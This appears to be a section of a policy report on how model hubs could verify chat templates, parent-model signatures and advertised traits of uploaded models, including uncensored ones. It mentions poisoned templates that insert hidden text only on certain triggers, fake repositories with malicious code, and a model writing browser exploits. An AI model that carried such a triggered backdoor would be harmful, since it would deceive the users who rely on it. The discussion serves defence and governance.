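### Testing the prompt

A hub could also check the text that a model receives, which doesn't require running the model. It could give each repository's chat template the same invented conversation, with a system message, two questions, a tool request and a tool result, each containing a distinctive word. The test would then check four things:

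1. Every distinctive word appears exactly once and in the right order.
2. The tokenizer turns each marker between speakers into a single token.
3. The settings list the marker that closes the model's turn as an end token.
4. The prompt matches the one that the stated parent's template produces.

The third check would have caught the wrong end token in Microsoft's first release of Phi-4, and the fourth would have caught the list notation in huihui-ai's Gemma 4 prompts. Hugging Face served Ollama users a 159-byte template that had no place for tool results, and that template would have failed the first check. In that case the hub would have been checking its own conversion, since bartowski's file was correct.

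This is the least demanding of the possible duties. The template and tokenizer are small, and an ordinary processor can render a conversation in seconds. At five seconds each, a single processor could check all 226,310 GGUF repositories in about 13 days. The hub would have to run templates in isolation, because each is a small program and some of the malicious repositories in the November scan contained poisoned templates. Comparing prompts could expose a template that always inserts hidden text, but might miss one that inserts it only when, for example, the user mentions a bank.

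False alarms would come mainly from deliberate changes. Unsloth alters Qwen's template to support certain coding tools, and people disagree about whether Gemma 4 should receive its earlier reasoning between tool calls. A hub therefore shouldn't treat every difference as an error. It could display the two prompts side by side and let the publisher explain the difference. A redistributor would need to write only one sentence per model family. Unlike the first three checks, the fourth also requires the repository to name its parent model, and most don't.

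Hub checks would still miss some faults. Phi-4's later problem of ending short answers with a second end token, for example, appears only when the model runs. An application can also ignore the template that the hub tested.

### Verifying the parent model

A hub could verify parentage by comparing a derivative's weights with those of known parents, but it would need reference copies it can trust. The original developer would hash each released file and add a digital signature to the list of hashes, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The hub would compare samples of the weights in new uploads with the signed release. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their changes, but a signature on a derivative proves only who uploaded it, not which model it came from.

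A hub could do the comparison even faster than Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, because the hub already has the files. Most of the new work would fall on the few dozen developers whose base models account for most derivatives. These developers have staff who can sign a release, and they benefit when people can tell a genuine copy from a fake.

This duty is also useful for security because some uploads are fakes. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) lists six more repositories with malicious code similar to that in the fake OpenAI model. One was named Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF, like the stacked model a hobbyist had made. Checking for OpenAI's signature would have exposed the fake OpenAI model immediately. The hobbyist's model had no well-known company behind it, so users would have needed a way to find the maker's account and key.

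A false mismatch would hurt small publishers most, since they are least likely to have training records to defend themselves with. A private message asking the publisher to correct the parent field would do less damage than a public warning. Casper and colleagues still list methods for tracing models among the open technical problems, so a hub should also let publishers appeal to a person.

Signing reference models would help people find the derivatives of a faulty one after it is repaired, and it would give Hurtado's audit for removed refusals the trusted reference it needs. A signature would not show that the reference or its derivatives work, because a signed reference can be faulty, as Phi-4's first release was.

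### Testing whether the label is true

The most ambitious duty would be to test the trait that a publisher advertises. Take Audnai's claim that its GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. For a refusal rate p, the number of requests needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is about

n = 3.84 · p(1 − p) / m²

Testing to a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 107 requests, and testing to 2.5 points takes about 427. At 500 tokens per answer and 50 tokens a second, the smaller test takes 18 minutes on a machine that can run the model, not counting any test of the parent for comparison. Running a model as large as GLM-5.3 for that long would require expensive hardware.

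The errors are harder to control than the cost. Judge models can differ widely on the same responses, so the choice of judge could decide whether a model passes. Publishers can't check the result if the hub keeps its test requests secret, but publishing the requests would let people train models to pass.

Many labels also have no agreed test. "Uncensored" can mean at least four different things, and "better at fiction" is largely a matter of taste. To test such a label, a hub would have to pick a definition, and publishers who honestly meant something else would fail the test. This would hurt hobbyists more than companies, since a company can run its own evaluation and contest the result.

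The hub couldn't certify some labels even if they were true. If its staff confirmed that dealignai's model writes working ransomware, they would have strong evidence that the model breaks the content policy, and the obvious response would be to remove it rather than certify it.

### The case against certifying that models work

The ransomware example leads to a more general problem with quality control. The argument runs as follows:

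1. A hub that finds and repairs faults makes models more dependable for everyone who downloads them.
2. Some of those people want to do harm, and some derivatives are made for them.
3. Certification therefore helps some harmful users.
4. Leaving the faults in place harms legitimate users and misleads researchers.
5. It does not stop skilled attackers, who can repair a template or remove refusals themselves.
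6. So a hub does some harm whether or not it certifies models.

Hugging Face's experience supports the fourth premise. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company turned to a Chinese model during an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards in American models hindered its defence. If the model's file had contained a template that broke tool calls, the defenders could have lost time. 何 reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, also sees unrestricted models as useful for professionals investigating vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, disagrees that such benefits outweigh the risks.

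Faults also tend to cost an attacker less than an ordinary user, because an attacker can often try again automatically. 何 reports that in tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 developed a working attack on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

A fault that halved the success rate to 6% would lower this only to 71%. Someone relying on a model for a medical translation may have just one attempt and no way to notice a mistake.

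The fifth premise is weaker than it looks because it leaves out people who can only use finished models. But relying on faults to stop these people is a poor safety policy, because the faults occur at random, affect harmless models too, and disappear as soon as one redistributor uploads a good conversion.

The dilemma also applies to only a small share of models. On the highest count, uncensored models and their copies make up about 0.4% of repositories on Hugging Face. People can misuse ordinary models too, but the case for letting an ordinary coding model work properly does not depend on what happens to uncensored ones. The hub can remove models that violate its content policy instead of leaving them online in the hope that they don't work. The difficult cases are general-purpose uncensored models, which have both legitimate and harmful users and which Hugging Face mostly tolerates.

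### Checking whether labels are true, but not whether models are useful

Hubs could verify what publishers claim without judging model quality. A hub would correct a mislabelled parent model or licence but would not rank or improve models. One advantage is that this would treat everyone alike, since nobody has a legitimate interest in a false label.

The distinction works well for facts about identity. Confirming that a model comes from Qwen3.8-27B, or that a file has 8-bit weights, helps researchers, licence holders and people who need to know about a security flaw. An attacker learns little from this, because someone who wants an uncensored model can already see its name and doesn't much care whether the licence is right.

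The case for checking labels is weaker when the label describes a model's performance. If a publisher advertises a model as "uncensored" and the hub confirms it, the hub has identified a model that will comply with harmful requests. If the hub tested every such model and published only the failures, users could still assume that the rest had passed. The hub could avoid this by investigating only when it receives a complaint, but it would then miss false labels on models that few people use.

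A rule about truthfulness also gives publishers a reason to claim less. A publisher who removes "refuses 7.5% of harmful requests" from a model card can't be tested on it, and users lose a claim they could have checked. Hubs could limit this effect by requiring a few facts they can verify easily, especially the parent model and how the publisher changed it. They would have to accept "unknown" as an answer, because people who merge old models may not know a model's full history.

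Hubs can therefore verify the identity of all models, and check that prompts and files are intact, without measuring how well a model matches its label. Checking prompts and files still makes some harmful models more dependable, because a corrected template works for an uncensored model as well as for its parent. That seems acceptable, since a skilled person can easily copy the official template anyway, and many legitimate users would never think to look for it.

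### Who should do the work

Most of these duties should not fall on hobbyists. 10a Labs found that 61% of the producers of uncensored models had published only one. If a fault turns up months later, many of them will have lost interest. Requiring test reports before publication would discourage harmless experiments as much as harmful ones. Someone who publishes a merge as a joke should describe it honestly but shouldn't have to benchmark it.

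Automatic checks by the hub would require much less work from hobbyists. The publisher would upload the model as usual and receive a message such as "this template drops system messages" or "these weights do not match the stated parent". A model with an unresolved warning could stay online unless the scan found malware. A hobbyist would not have to do much more than correct a field unless the hub made an error.

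Redistributors can reasonably do more, because a single improvement to their scripts affects thousands of files. The five largest that 10a Labs identified made 56% of the compressed repackagings. Redistributors also know exactly what they changed. They can check that the converted file produces the same prompts as the original and nearly the same probabilities, though they can't be expected to know whether a fine-tune writes good fiction. These checks would have caught the MiniMax files whose perplexity was "not a number", if the test text was long enough.

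Some of these accounts belong to individuals or small teams, not companies that can absorb extra costs. 10a Labs describes RichardErkhov as a student in Cyprus with more than 26,000 models, and tensorblock as a three-person conversion service. Comparing every file with its original would take a lot of computing time, so uploaders could test one file of each size when they first convert a model family, then test a sample of the rest. If Hugging Face required more than that, some might move to another hub and take useful models with them. Hugging Face could instead supply the test program and the computing time, and show on each model's page whether the conversion had passed.
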